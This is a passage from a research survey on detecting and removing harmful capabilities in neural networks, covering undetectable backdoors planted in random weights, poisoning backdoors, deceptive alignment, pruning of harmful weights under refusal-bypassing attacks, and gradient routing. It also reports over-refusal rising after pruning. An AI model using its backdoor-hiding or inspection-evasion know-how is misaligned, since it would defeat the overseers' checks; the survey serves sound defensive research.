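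The toy network shows the same symmetry between its two inputs. It outputs 0.30 when only x₁ is on and 0.63 when only x₂ is on. Swapping the weights on the two inputs swaps these outputs. Suppose one input will come to mean "asks for a poison" and the other "asks for a loaf of bread", and a high output means "help". An inspector who doesn't know which input is which has no reason to prefer either network.

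In general, let π be any reordering of the tokens, and let πθ₀ be the initial weights with the tokens' lists reordered in the same way. Then

p(πθ₀) = p(θ₀)  and  f(πx; πθ₀) = πf(x; θ₀)

where p is the probability density of a draw. Suppose a test finds some pattern in θ₀ that seems to link a question about poison to a useful answer. An equally likely draw has the same pattern linking a question about bread to its answer. Without knowledge of the training data, no test can favour "harmful" over "harmless" outputs.

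The vocabulary is usually public, so an inspector could look up which list of weights belongs to "anthrax" and delete it. But that list is not unusual before training, and the network could still learn the same facts about anthrax from text that uses other words.

The symmetry argument is strongest for harmful knowledge, which is always knowledge about something in particular. It is weaker for a deceptive agent, because it doesn't rule out that the machinery for planning has a recognisable form whatever words the agent uses. If it does, a test could look for that form without knowing what any token means. But a random network almost certainly contains no working agent to find, and an agent's plans count as deceptive only if it behaves differently in training and elsewhere, which depends on the training data. The symmetry argument also assumes that the initial weights really were drawn at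 random.

### Predicting the result from the training data

One objection is that developers know their training data. The initial weights, the text, its order and any other random choices determine the result of training, apart from small numerical differences between computers. Someone who knew all of these could in principle work out which initial weights would contribute to a dangerous circuit.

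This objection is correct, so the symmetry argument rules out only methods that ignore the data. But the only reliable way to do the calculation is to train the network. The tangent-space formula is a possible shortcut, but it requires running the network to compute its gradients on the training examples, and it is inaccurate for most language model training.

Some of a model's abilities are easier to predict than its final weights. In the PolyPythias experiments, linguistic abilities appeared at similar stages of training in models with different seeds, so a developer could predict some abilities from the training text without knowing the initial weights. Such predictions would help the developer decide what text to include, but they don't identify any weights to remove, because they are the same for every set of initial weights.

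Initial weights could account only for differences between models that start from different random draws of those weights, and these differences are much harder to predict. In the faulty Pythia models, a small disturbance just after the draw changed the final weights about as much as a new data order did. The behaviour may be less sensitive than the weights, but nobody has yet shown that an inspector can predict it from an untrained language model.

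### Backdoors hidden in the random draw

An attacker who controls the random draw can break the symmetry. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company might keep a secret key for changing any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. The bank receives the network and wants to know whether it has such a backdoor.

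Let h be the classifier that honest training produces and h̃ the one with the backdoor. Both are random, because training uses random numbers. The backdoor is "white-box undetectable" if every efficient algorithm A that receives the complete network satisfies

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

where negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any power of n, the security parameter. An inspector therefore does essentially no better than guessing, even with every weight in view.

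Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist for two learning methods. One is Random Fourier Features, which keeps a first layer of random weights fixed and trains only what comes after it. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm correctly on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The backdoor is then undetectable even if the bank also sees the training data and the random numbers, provided that Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. This problem is roughly to detect a faint wave pattern hidden in random-looking data. It is hard if certain lattice problems that cryptographers already rely on are hard in the worst case.

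The other result covers networks with one hidden layer of random max(0, …) units. It assumes that Sparse PCA is hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can find a weak pattern affecting only a few of many measurements. Researchers connect this assumption to the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutual acquaintances hidden in a large random social network.

These theorems are the most serious limit on inspecting a network before training, because the tampering is in the initial weights themselves. If their assumptions hold, no efficient test of the weights alone can catch every backdoor of this kind. But removal doesn't always require detection, since a developer worried about a supplier's initial weights can draw new ones. The bank could also supply the random numbers, or several parties could generate them jointly so that no single one controls the result.

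The theorems are not evidence that honestly drawn weights contain backdoors. They also cover methods that keep the tampered layer fixed, whereas ordinary training changes every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how far these white-box backdoors can survive further gradient descent, but they show that another kind, which uses digital signatures and works in any model, can survive it. This second kind is undetectable only to someone who can query the model but can't read its weights.

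### Limits on what an attacker can hide

Ordinary data poisoning doesn't provide the same secrecy. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels on training examples. Suppose an attacker uses a sample S of inputs, each labelled as a trigger or not, to train a model that responds to the right triggers. The trained model can itself be used to recognise triggers:

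h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

Here B checks whether the backdoor responds to input x. A defender with a labelled sample as large as the attacker's can run the same training and obtain a similar recogniser. So if an attacker can easily teach the model a trigger rule from examples, a defender can feasibly learn that rule from the same number of examples.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret key was a single position in the input, the attack succeeded and the defender could reconstruct the rule. When the key was chosen to make learning the rule as hard as solving a cryptographic problem, the attack failed and the defender could not reconstruct the rule.

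The proof doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues because it requires the initial weights to be independent of the trigger rule. It also assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, so it doesn't show that anyone could find the rule from the weights alone. Reconstructing a trigger rule is a separate problem from discovering that a backdoor exists.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a game in which an attacker changes a function so that it misbehaves on a randomly chosen trigger, and a defender must recognise that trigger as an input. If both sides have unlimited computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning the function from examples. If computing power is limited, defence is strictly easier than learning, but impossible for functions complex enough to support obfuscation. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that its code reveals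 nothing useful beyond what the program does.

This doesn't rule out good defences in restricted cases. But a large neural network can in principle imitate very general programs, so a single method is unlikely to work for every possible network. Even where defence is possible in this game, the defender has an actual input to judge, which someone inspecting random weights before training lacks.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

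The undetectability theorems concern networks that an adversary designed. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, are more optimistic about explaining networks in general. They start from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics should have a reason.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. A reversible circuit takes a string of 3n zeros and ones and outputs a string of the same length, and no two inputs give the same output. A circuit C has the property P(C) if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

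For n = 10, about a million (2²⁰) inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each would have a one in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or one in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that produced none would be an extraordinary coincidence unless its structure explained why.

The conjecture is that an efficient checking program V exists that takes a circuit and a piece of advice, and that meets two conditions:

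- For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice makes V accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

If the computational no-coincidence conjecture is true, every circuit with the property has a short, checkable sign of it, and such signs are rare in random circuits. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions. The conjecture remains unproved.

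Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose replacing the circuits with randomly initialised neural networks. This requires a typical network's outputs for different inputs to be nearly independent, so that any striking pattern among them is a coincidence. They prove that wide networks have this property exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The function max(0, z) averages about 0.40, so it meets this condition only after that average is subtracted.

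The conjecture is encouraging for weight-only inspection in one respect, because it suggests that a network with a remarkable property contains a reason for it that somebody could check without trying every input. But it doesn't provide a way to find that reason, and somebody has to specify the property in advance. It also suggests that ordinary random networks usually have no special structure to find, which fits the evidence that training creates most of the structure that makes a network useful or dangerous.

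### Estimating a random network's output without running it

ARC has made more concrete progress on a simpler problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the average output of a random MLP, a plain network of fully connected layers like the toy one, without running it on any inputs. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results.

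The toy network shows the basic idea. Suppose both inputs follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1.

1. The total arriving at h₁ is 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂. It has mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.
2. The total arriving at h₂ has mean 0 and variance 0.25 + 0.81 = 1.06, so its standard deviation is about 1.03.
3. The average of max(0, z) for a normal variable with mean 0 is about 0.399 times its standard deviation. The averages of h₁ and h₂ are therefore 0.399 and 0.411.
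4. The average output is 0.5 × 0.399 + 0.7 × 0.411, or about 0.487.

In a deeper network, the values arriving at later layers are no longer exactly normal. Wu and colleagues track the differences layer by layer using cumulants, a series of numbers that starts with the means and covariances and continues with terms that are zero for a normal distribution. In a wide enough network with n units per layer, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ.

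They prove that, for a fixed depth and a sufficiently small error ε, their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU, max(0, x). With 256 units per layer and the same amount of computation, the best versions had roughly 1,000 times less error than sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less in networks with four. In networks with eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling at the highest order tested.

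The method is particularly good at estimating the probability of rare events, which matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed 3. Sampling N inputs gives a worse estimate than guessing zero when the true probability is below 1/N, because the sample will usually contain no such outputs. Their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples, and its relative error was below 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, a hundred times lower than 1/N for that many samples.

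Their result shows that some things can be learned about a random network's behaviour without running it. This doesn't conflict with the symmetry argument, because the researchers specify the event whose probability the algorithm estimates. The algorithm can estimate how often an output exceeds 3, but it can't determine whether exceeding 3 is harmful. It also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, such as a normal distribution, and nobody has one for the text people send to a chatbot.

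More importantly, the estimate is guaranteed to be accurate only at initialisation, when the network can do little harm. Wu and colleagues suggest treating a partly trained network's weights as a structured part plus a random part, and expect that finding the structured part will require a record of the training. They conjecture that, given such a record, some method that analyses the weights can match any other way of estimating a network's behaviour. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the same research, calls a version of this idea the "matching sampling principle".

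None of the researchers discussed here, including Wu and colleagues, tried to remove a dangerous circuit from an untrained network. ARC hopes to use the probability estimates during training. A network may never encounter a rare catastrophe in ordinary training and so never learn to avoid it, but an estimate of the catastrophe's probability could provide a gradient even if it never occurs. As a first test, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one using only such estimates. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

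According to Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a full version of the method would have to handle realistic inputs, and somebody would have to supply a mathematical function that scores how good the model's outputs are. If everything worked, developers could detect deceptive alignment as it formed and train against it. This is a more plausible goal than finding a deceptive circuit in random weights, because the method would track the network as it learns and compare it with a definition of good behaviour.

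## Cutting harmful weights out of trained models

Researchers can get a trained model to produce harmful answers, work out which weights contribute most to them, and set those weights to zero. They can't do this with random weights, which have no behaviour to inspect. Experiments on trained models show when harmful weights become separable from useful ones, and whether a behaviour returns after researchers remove the weights behind it, but they don't directly test removal before training.

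### Backdoored tickets

An early link between lottery tickets and harmful behaviour came from image classifiers with planted backdoors. In *Quarantine*, Tianlong Chen and colleagues (2022) applied magnitude pruning to such classifiers and found that the backdoor survived better than the ability to classify clean images. At high sparsity, some sub-networks performed at chance on clean images but still responded to the trigger almost every time. Chen and colleagues called such a sub-network a "winning Trojan ticket" and used it to reconstruct the trigger.

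A small part of a trained network can therefore hold a backdoor. But the poisoned training data put it there, so the finding is not evidence that the initial weights contained it. The finding also shows a risk of using pruning as a defence, since removing the smallest weights can destroy the network's useful ability before it removes the backdoor. The channel pruning method that Zheng and colleagues published in the same year worked because it removed unusually sensitive channels instead of small weights.

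### Scoring weights by their part in harmful answers

Later work moved from planted backdoors to harmful abilities that language models pick up in ordinary training. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) pruned weights from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, three models tuned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They present pruning as a way to study models, not as a safety measure ready for use.

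Their score is the SNIP score, a weight times its gradient, but without the absolute value. The gradient is of the loss on a harmful answer, which is low when the model is likely to give that answer. Setting a weight to zero changes this loss by about minus the weight's score. Suppose two weights both equal 0.5 and have gradients of −0.2 and 0.2, so their scores are −0.1 and 0.1. Removing the first weight would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely, while removing the second would make it more likely. SNIP would give both weights a score of 0.1, so its scores don't show which weight makes the harmful answer more likely and which makes it less likely.

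The method has four steps.

1. Collect harmful requests with harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues used 412 requests, answered by a copy of the same model whose refusals they had disabled.
2. Average each weight's score over these examples and list the weights with the most negative averages.
3. Score the weights again on 412 harmless instructions and answers, this time with absolute values, and list the weights that matter most for ordinary use.
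4. Set to zero every weight that is on the first list but not on the second.

In symbols, the weights to remove are the set difference

S(p, q) = S_harm(q) − S_useful(p)

where q and p are the shares of the network's weights on the two lists. The protected list was 10 to 17.5 times as long as the list of candidates. Orgad and colleagues chose p and q by trying many settings on 100 further harmful requests and on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. The final cut removed about 0.0005% of the weights, which in the Llama model is only about 40,000 out of 8 billion.

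### How much the cut removes

The team scored answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, a classifier that gives high scores only to answers that comply with a harmful request and provide specific, relevant information. Models trained for safety already refuse most harmful requests, so the team also tested them under attacks that bypass refusal.

Under one such attack, Llama's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.04, and the 14-billion-weight Qwen model's fell from 0.17 to zero. Both models also lost a modest amount of ordinary ability. Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 68% to 64%, and its average on other benchmarks fell from 63% to 58%. The Qwen model lost about four points on both measures.

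Two controls show that the choice of weights matters. Removing the same number of random weights, matched for size, had practically no effect on harmfulness or ordinary ability. Removing the weights ranked just below the chosen ones reduced harmfulness less than removing the chosen ones did, and the difference was largest in the Qwen models under strong attack. SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow never passed a comparable test on untrained networks.

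Pruning made harmful answers much rarer but did not remove the models' ability to produce them. It was less effective when an attack also disabled the model's refusals. On requests like those used to choose the weights, the best settings still reduced harmfulness by 82% to 95% while lowering TriviaQA scores by at most five points. But in a test with 150 requests, using the weights chosen for the main experiments, Llama's harmfulness score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned 32-billion-weight Qwen model still scored 0.46. Some attacks that rely on very long prompts also succeeded. At one prompt length, the pruned Llama model scored 0.245, slightly worse than the unpruned model's 0.218, although both pruned Qwen models stayed below 0.05 at every length.

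### One mechanism for many harms

To test whether the weights serve one kind of harm or many, Orgad and colleagues repeated the procedure with requests from a single category, leaving out any that overlapped with the category they would test. Removing weights chosen using malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The effect transferred between all the categories. The lists of weights for different harms also overlapped more with one another than with a list for answering factual questions.

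Orgad and colleagues conclude that the models have a unified mechanism for producing harmful content. The evidence also fits a narrower reading, that the shared weights have more to do with alignment training than with harm itself. These categories have little in common as subjects, but alignment training teaches models to refuse all of them.

The side effects support the narrower reading. The pruned Llama model refused 70.1% of harmless questions about personal finance, a subject close to some that models learn to refuse, up from 2.3% before pruning. The Qwen models usually still answered, but the smaller one apologised first in 73% of cases and the larger in 46%, while neither had done so before pruning. The standard benchmarks had not detected these side effects. Orgad and colleagues connect them to the content that the models have learned to refuse.

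The researchers also tested whether their method could remove any ability, since its success with harmful answers would then reveal little. They used it to find the weights most responsible for answering 1,000 TriviaQA questions and removed increasing numbers of them. The method failed to isolate factual knowledge: in all three models, factual accuracy and the ability to produce harmful answers declined together, roughly in a straight line. Harmful answers therefore depend on a set of weights that is unusually easy to separate from the rest of the model, whereas factual knowledge is mixed in with everything else.

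This is a problem for removing a harmful capability such as helping somebody make a pathogen, because much of that capability is factual knowledge, which the pruning leaves in place. When the researchers bypassed refusals, the pruned Llama model could still explain why a request was harmful, scoring 4.2 out of 5 compared with 4.6 before pruning. The smaller Qwen model scored 3.9 compared with 5.0. Without the bypass, the pruned Qwen model refused 99% of requests for such explanations, up from 1%. The pruned Llama model also became worse at recognising harm, labelling 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%.

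The harmful weights are few but not all in one place. Disabling refusal took only five to seven consecutive layers out of 32 to 64. Orgad and colleagues searched for a similarly short stretch that would stop harmful answers but didn't find one. In Llama, the shortest stretch that reproduced the full effect was half the network, and in the Qwen models even half wasn't enough. An inspector looking for a self-contained dangerous module in these models would probably miss the weights identified by scoring.

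### Alignment training makes harmful weights separable

The results on timing are the most relevant to early removal. Orgad and colleagues applied their method to checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, that its developers had published from successive stages of training. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness they could achieve without the model losing more than five points on TriviaQA. They tested the stronger attack only on the later checkpoints, which had learned to follow instructions.

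| Stage completed | Reduction when an attack bypasses refusals | Reduction when it also disables refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training | 37.1% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 46.4% | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 70.4% | not tested |
| Imitating example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Learning to prefer better answers | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

Pruning the model after it was trained on example answers seemed at first to work well, but most of the benefit disappeared when the attack disabled refusals, because pruning had mainly made the model refuse more. Pruning had to come after preference training to greatly reduce the model's ability to produce harmful answers when it wasn't refusing.

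Other models show a similar pattern. Under the weaker attack, the same method reduced harmfulness by 47.5% in the pre-trained Llama model and by 92.2% in the version with alignment training. Under the stronger attack, it reduced harmfulness by only 12.2% in an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B without explicit safety training. The pre-trained Qwen models are an exception, with reductions of about 93%. They also already refused many harmful requests, which Orgad and colleagues take as a sign that their pre-training text included examples related to alignment.

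These comparisons don't isolate the cause, because each stage differs from the last in data and length as well as objective. Orgad and colleagues say that only a controlled training experiment could show which part of the process separates the weights. The separation also depends on model size. In the smallest Qwen model they tested, with 1.5 billion weights, harmful and useful abilities were inseparable, and in the 7-billion-weight version, separating them involved a significant tradeoff.

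Still, the order of events counts against early removal. After its main pre-training, OLMo could already write harmful text, scoring 0.70 under the weaker attack, but removing that ability meant removing much that was useful. Any separation between harmful and useful abilities comes mostly from later training that is itself about harm. An untrained network has neither the ability nor the separation, so anyone choosing a mask early would have to predict an arrangement that alignment training has not yet produced.

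### "Unsafe tickets"

In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) explicitly connect this kind of pruning with the lottery ticket hypothesis. They suggest that language models keep unsafe behaviour from pre-training in sparse sub-networks, which they call unsafe tickets, and that removing these leaves a "safety ticket" that is still useful.

Their method needs no gradients. It collects safe and unsafe answers from the model and scores each weight by its size multiplied by the activity of its input while the model writes the answer. It then divides the score for unsafe answers by the score for safe ones:

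I = S_unsafe / (S_safe + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 whose input has an activity of 6 during unsafe answers and 2 during safe ones scores 3 and 1, a ratio of about 3. A weight of 0.1 on the same input scores 0.6 and 0.2, which is also a ratio of about 3. The size of the weight nearly cancels out, so the ratio mainly picks out inputs that are more active during unsafe answers, not individual weights.

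The program combines these ratios into a score for each weight matrix, removes 10% of the weights from the highest-scoring matrix, recalculates, and repeats until it has removed 3% of the model. A more thorough version, called beam search, keeps the five best candidates after each round. The table shows results for Mistral-7B. "Over-refusal" is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refuses. Another language model rated usefulness from 1 to 10.

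| Method | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| Preference training | 17.0% | 23.7% | 7.95 |
| Fine-tuning to give random output to unsafe requests | 0% | 100% | 8.16 |
| Long safety prompt | 0% | 59.7% | 7.33 |
| Pruning 3% in one pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Repeated pruning | 1.67% | 46.0% | 6.96 |
| Repeated pruning with beam search | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

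Beam search nearly eliminated the unsafe answers, but over-refusal doubled, from 22.7% to 46.0%, and usefulness fell from 8.07 to 7.13. Si and colleagues call the loss of utility minimal, which understates it. Part of the gain in safety comes from refusing more often, as the refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%.

The figures also depend on the classifier that labelled answers as unsafe. Its developer reports that it catches 69% of unsafe content, so the true rates of unsafe answers are probably higher both before and after pruning. Its labels did, though, match those of another language model on 84% of answers.

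The trade-off varied between models. In two larger Mistral models, with 12 and 23 billion weights, unsafe answers fell from 24.2% to 4.33% and from 15.8% to 3.83%, while over-refusal rose by about eight points in each. In Gemma-7B, unsafe answers fell from 5.67% to 1.00%, but over-refusal rose from 42.5% to 65.0%. In a version of Llama 3 whose safety training had worn off during later fine-tuning, unsafe answers fell from 20.2% to 3.67% and over-refusal also fell, from 43.0% to 24.3%. Four automated attacks succeeded 0.67% to 21.8% of the time against the pruned Mistral-7B, compared with 45.7% to 54.0% against the original.

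Si and colleagues borrow the term "ticket" for a result that would be just as interesting without it, but none of this tests a claim about lottery tickets. They start from trained models, never reset a weight to an earlier value, and never train a sub-network alone. Their "safety ticket" also contains about 97% of the model, so it isn't a small sub-network.

The weights that Orgad and colleagues found aren't a ticket in the original sense either, though for a different reason. Removing them makes harmful answers much rarer, which shows that they are necessary for those answers, at least in the model's present state, but not that they are sufficient. A winning ticket is defined by what it can do alone, and the 40,000 weights in Llama can't write a sentence without the billions of others.

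Si and colleagues also removed about 6,000 times as large a share of the model as Orgad and colleagues did. The methods, models and tests all differ, so neither share measures how much of a language model is "unsafe".

### Removed behaviour can return

A model that has lost a behaviour may learn it again. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) pruned the neurons most closely associated with a concept and then retrained the models, which quickly regained their performance. The concept reappeared partly in earlier layers and partly in neurons that already responded to related meanings. *Cyclic Ablation* repeatedly removed features linked to deception from a small language model, but further training brought the deceptive behaviour back every time, and the model's general command of language got worse with each cycle. The paper contrasts localised and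 distributed accounts of behaviour, and its results support the distributed account for this model.

Orgad and colleagues restored much of the harmful behaviour by fine-tuning their pruned models on just 30 harmful examples. After this fine-tuning, StrongREJECT scores for pruned and unpruned models often differed only slightly. Orgad and colleagues argue that these scores exaggerate the recovery, because the pruned models often copied the form of a harmful answer without its useful content. They therefore had another language model rate from 1 to 10 how much each answer would help a malicious user. The median rating for unpruned models was 9, while the pruned models had many more answers rated between 1 and 4.

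The recovery was therefore incomplete, but 30 examples is very little training. Relearning was easy partly because the pruning had left the underlying knowledge in place. An untrained network has no such knowledge to build on, but pre-training gives it far more than 30 chances to learn whatever an initial mask was meant to prevent.

### Pruning before fine-tuning

One of Orgad and colleagues' experiments comes closer to early removal, because they cut the weights first and trained the model afterwards. It concerns emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after developers fine-tune a model on narrow harmful data. For example, a Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice suggested that a user fed up with their husband should steal from him.

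Orgad and colleagues suspected that this happens because different kinds of harmful output share weights, so that changing the weights for one kind changes the others too. If so, removing the shared weights before fine-tuning should stop the behaviour from spreading. They tested this with three sets of harmful advice, on medicine, extreme sports and finance.

1. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on one set of advice and used it to identify the weights most responsible for that kind of output, again leaving out those needed for ordinary tasks.
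2. They went back to the original model and set these weights to zero.
3. They fine-tuned the pruned model on harmful advice.
4. They asked it open-ended questions and had GPT-4o, another language model, score the answers for alignment and coherence on scales of 0 to 100.

An answer counted as emergent misalignment if it scored below 30 for alignment, scored above 50 for coherence, and was outside the subject of the fine-tuning. The last condition excludes cases such as a model giving bad financial advice after training on bad financial advice, which doesn't show generalisation.

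Pruning substantially reduced the rate of such answers. In most cases it worked about as well when the pruned weights were identified using a different set of advice from the one used for fine-tuning, which supports the idea of shared weights. On the question about the husband, the fine-tuned Qwen model's answer scored 0.07 for alignment, while the pruned and fine-tuned version suggested couples therapy and scored 89.77. On a question about how to make money quickly, pruning raised the score of a model fine-tuned on extreme sports advice from 6.87 to 80.02. Orgad and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the effect, so the scores are not averages.

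Removing random weights of similar size had no such effect. Removing the weights that the earlier experiments had linked to answering harmful requests helped only occasionally, and much less. Complying with harmful requests and giving unprompted harmful advice therefore seem to depend on largely different weights, which weakens the claim that a single mechanism underlies harm.

The pruning might have worked by making the models worse at learning from the advice. To check, Orgad and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 prompts from the data they had used to choose the weights, with three seeds, and had a judge score the intended bad behaviour from 0 to 10. The models scored at most 0.54 before fine-tuning. After it, the pruned and unpruned models all scored almost equally high.

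This supports their explanation, because the cut limited how far the behaviour spread without impairing learning. But removing the weights did not prevent the behaviour itself. The researchers had chosen those weights because they contributed to it, yet a model without them learned it just as well. The third condition for early removal, that the behaviour doesn't form elsewhere, held for the broader misalignment but not for the behaviour in the training data.

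The pruning that reduced broader misalignment had advantages that nobody would have at initialisation. The model had already learned language, and its weights for giving advice were in place before pruning. The researchers also chose the settings that gave the lowest rate of misalignment after fine-tuning on the same kind of advice, so the results look somewhat better than those of a first attempt would. The models mostly kept their ordinary abilities, though pruning based on the extreme sports data significantly damaged the 14-billion-weight Qwen model's coding.

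Above all, they knew which weights to cut because they had already seen the result in a fine-tuned copy. One could try the same approach on an untrained network by training it once, finding the harmful weights, removing them from the initial weights and training again. This would resemble iterative magnitude pruning, except that the mask would remove the important weights instead of keeping them. Neither Orgad and colleagues nor Si and colleagues tried this. Grosse and Backes found that repeated runs from the same initial weights produce largely unrelated tickets, which is a reason to doubt that it would work. Even if it did, the first training run would produce the dangerous model that early removal is supposed to avoid.

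## Preventing a dangerous capability from forming, or fixing where it is stored

Developers can also act early without searching the random initial weights for a dangerous sub-network. They can keep dangerous material out of the training data, or let the network learn it only in weights chosen in advance, which they later delete. Both approaches require somebody to recognise dangerous data. This is easier than recognising dangerous weights, because the content of an article about anthrax does not depend on the random seed.

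### Choosing the place in advance

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which parts of a network learn from which training examples. Training normally calculates gradients by working backwards from the loss, one unit at a time. Gradient routing adds a factor α to each connection on the way back:

g(v) = Σᵤ α(v, u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v

Here g(v) is the gradient of the loss at unit v, and the sum covers every unit u that receives v's output. With α = 1 everywhere, this is ordinary training. Setting α to 0 on some connections stops an example from changing the weights behind them. The user chooses α separately for each kind of example, and the forward pass stays the same.

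In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserved a few attention heads and middle-layer units for the dangerous subject and sorted the training data into three groups.

1. For data labelled dangerous, the program runs the whole network and calculates all the gradients, then sets the gradients of the ordinary weights to zero. Only the reserved weights change.
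2. For data labelled harmless, it sets the reserved weights to zero during the forward pass. Only the ordinary weights change, and they learn to work without the reserved ones.
3. For unlabelled data, it trains the whole network as usual.
4. After training, it sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

Suppose we reserve h₂ and its three weights in the toy network. Let the input (3, 2) stand for a dangerous request, and let 1 be the answer a harmful model would give. Both units are active on this input, and h₁ contributes 0.10 of the total output of 0.31.

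The loss here is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1. Training on a labelled batch containing this example changes the reserved weights from −0.5, 0.9 and 0.7 to about −0.36, 1.00 and 0.72, which raises the output to 0.77. The weights of h₁ have not changed, so deleting h₂ now would lower the output to 0.10.

Now suppose the same example appears again in an unlabelled batch. All six weights change, but the error is only a third of what it was, so the weights of h₁ move a third as far as they would have without the labelled batch. Deleting h₂ then leaves an output of 0.18, compared with 0.33 if the network had seen only the unlabelled batch.

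Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Training on labelled examples builds features in the reserved region that also reduce error on similar unlabelled examples, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them. Shilov and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. In a model trained with their method, dangerous examples mostly updated the reserved weights even with the masking switched off. However, the ordinary weights received updates of similar size from dangerous and harmless data, so update size doesn't fully explain why so little dangerous knowledge reaches them.

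The developer can reserve almost any units, because units of the same kind are interchangeable before training. Routing works because the labels give the reserved units a particular role during training.

### What routing removes and what it costs

Cloud and colleagues first tested removal on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. They tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing removed more of that knowledge than filtering out the labelled stories did. But routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data they routed.

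They then trained a model with 700 million weights and routed 20 word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss more on ordinary text (from 2.93 to 4.86) than on virology text (from 2.60 to 4.28). The effect became selective only after the team fine-tuned the model briefly on ordinary text and then on two virology documents. The loss was then still 0.18 above its original level on virology text, but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The virology gap was almost as large when they left the 20 fragments out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than those words. However, fine-tuning on two documents is a very weak attempt to recover the capability.

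Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of missing labels more precisely. They trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 units in each layer for Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without labels. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This percentage, the leakage, stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, but they tested none larger than this one.

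Their more realistic test removed biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to do equally well on each subject. A high figure is good for biology and bad for the other subjects. The last column shows how many steps of fine-tuning brought performance on biology back to the ordinary model's level.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
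|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 95–96% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Filtering out related articles too | 95–96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |

The figures are negative because the filtered models used the saved computation to train on more articles about other subjects. For comparison, a standard unlearning method, which fine-tunes a trained model to scramble its representation of the unwanted subject, failed after 50 steps, each using about 260,000 tokens of biology text.

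Masking therefore held up about as well as filtering and far better than unlearning. Some of its advantage over filtering arose because the masked model was weaker in general. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, so that all the models had the same general knowledge, masking was about as durable as filtering out only the biology articles. Even before the deletion, the masked model had learned little biology and the figure was already 85%, presumably because the reserved part was so small. This would matter to a developer who also wanted to offer the full model to vetted biologists, but not to someone who only wanted the ability gone. A looser version of the method reduced the figure to 30% before deletion and still reached 88% afterwards.

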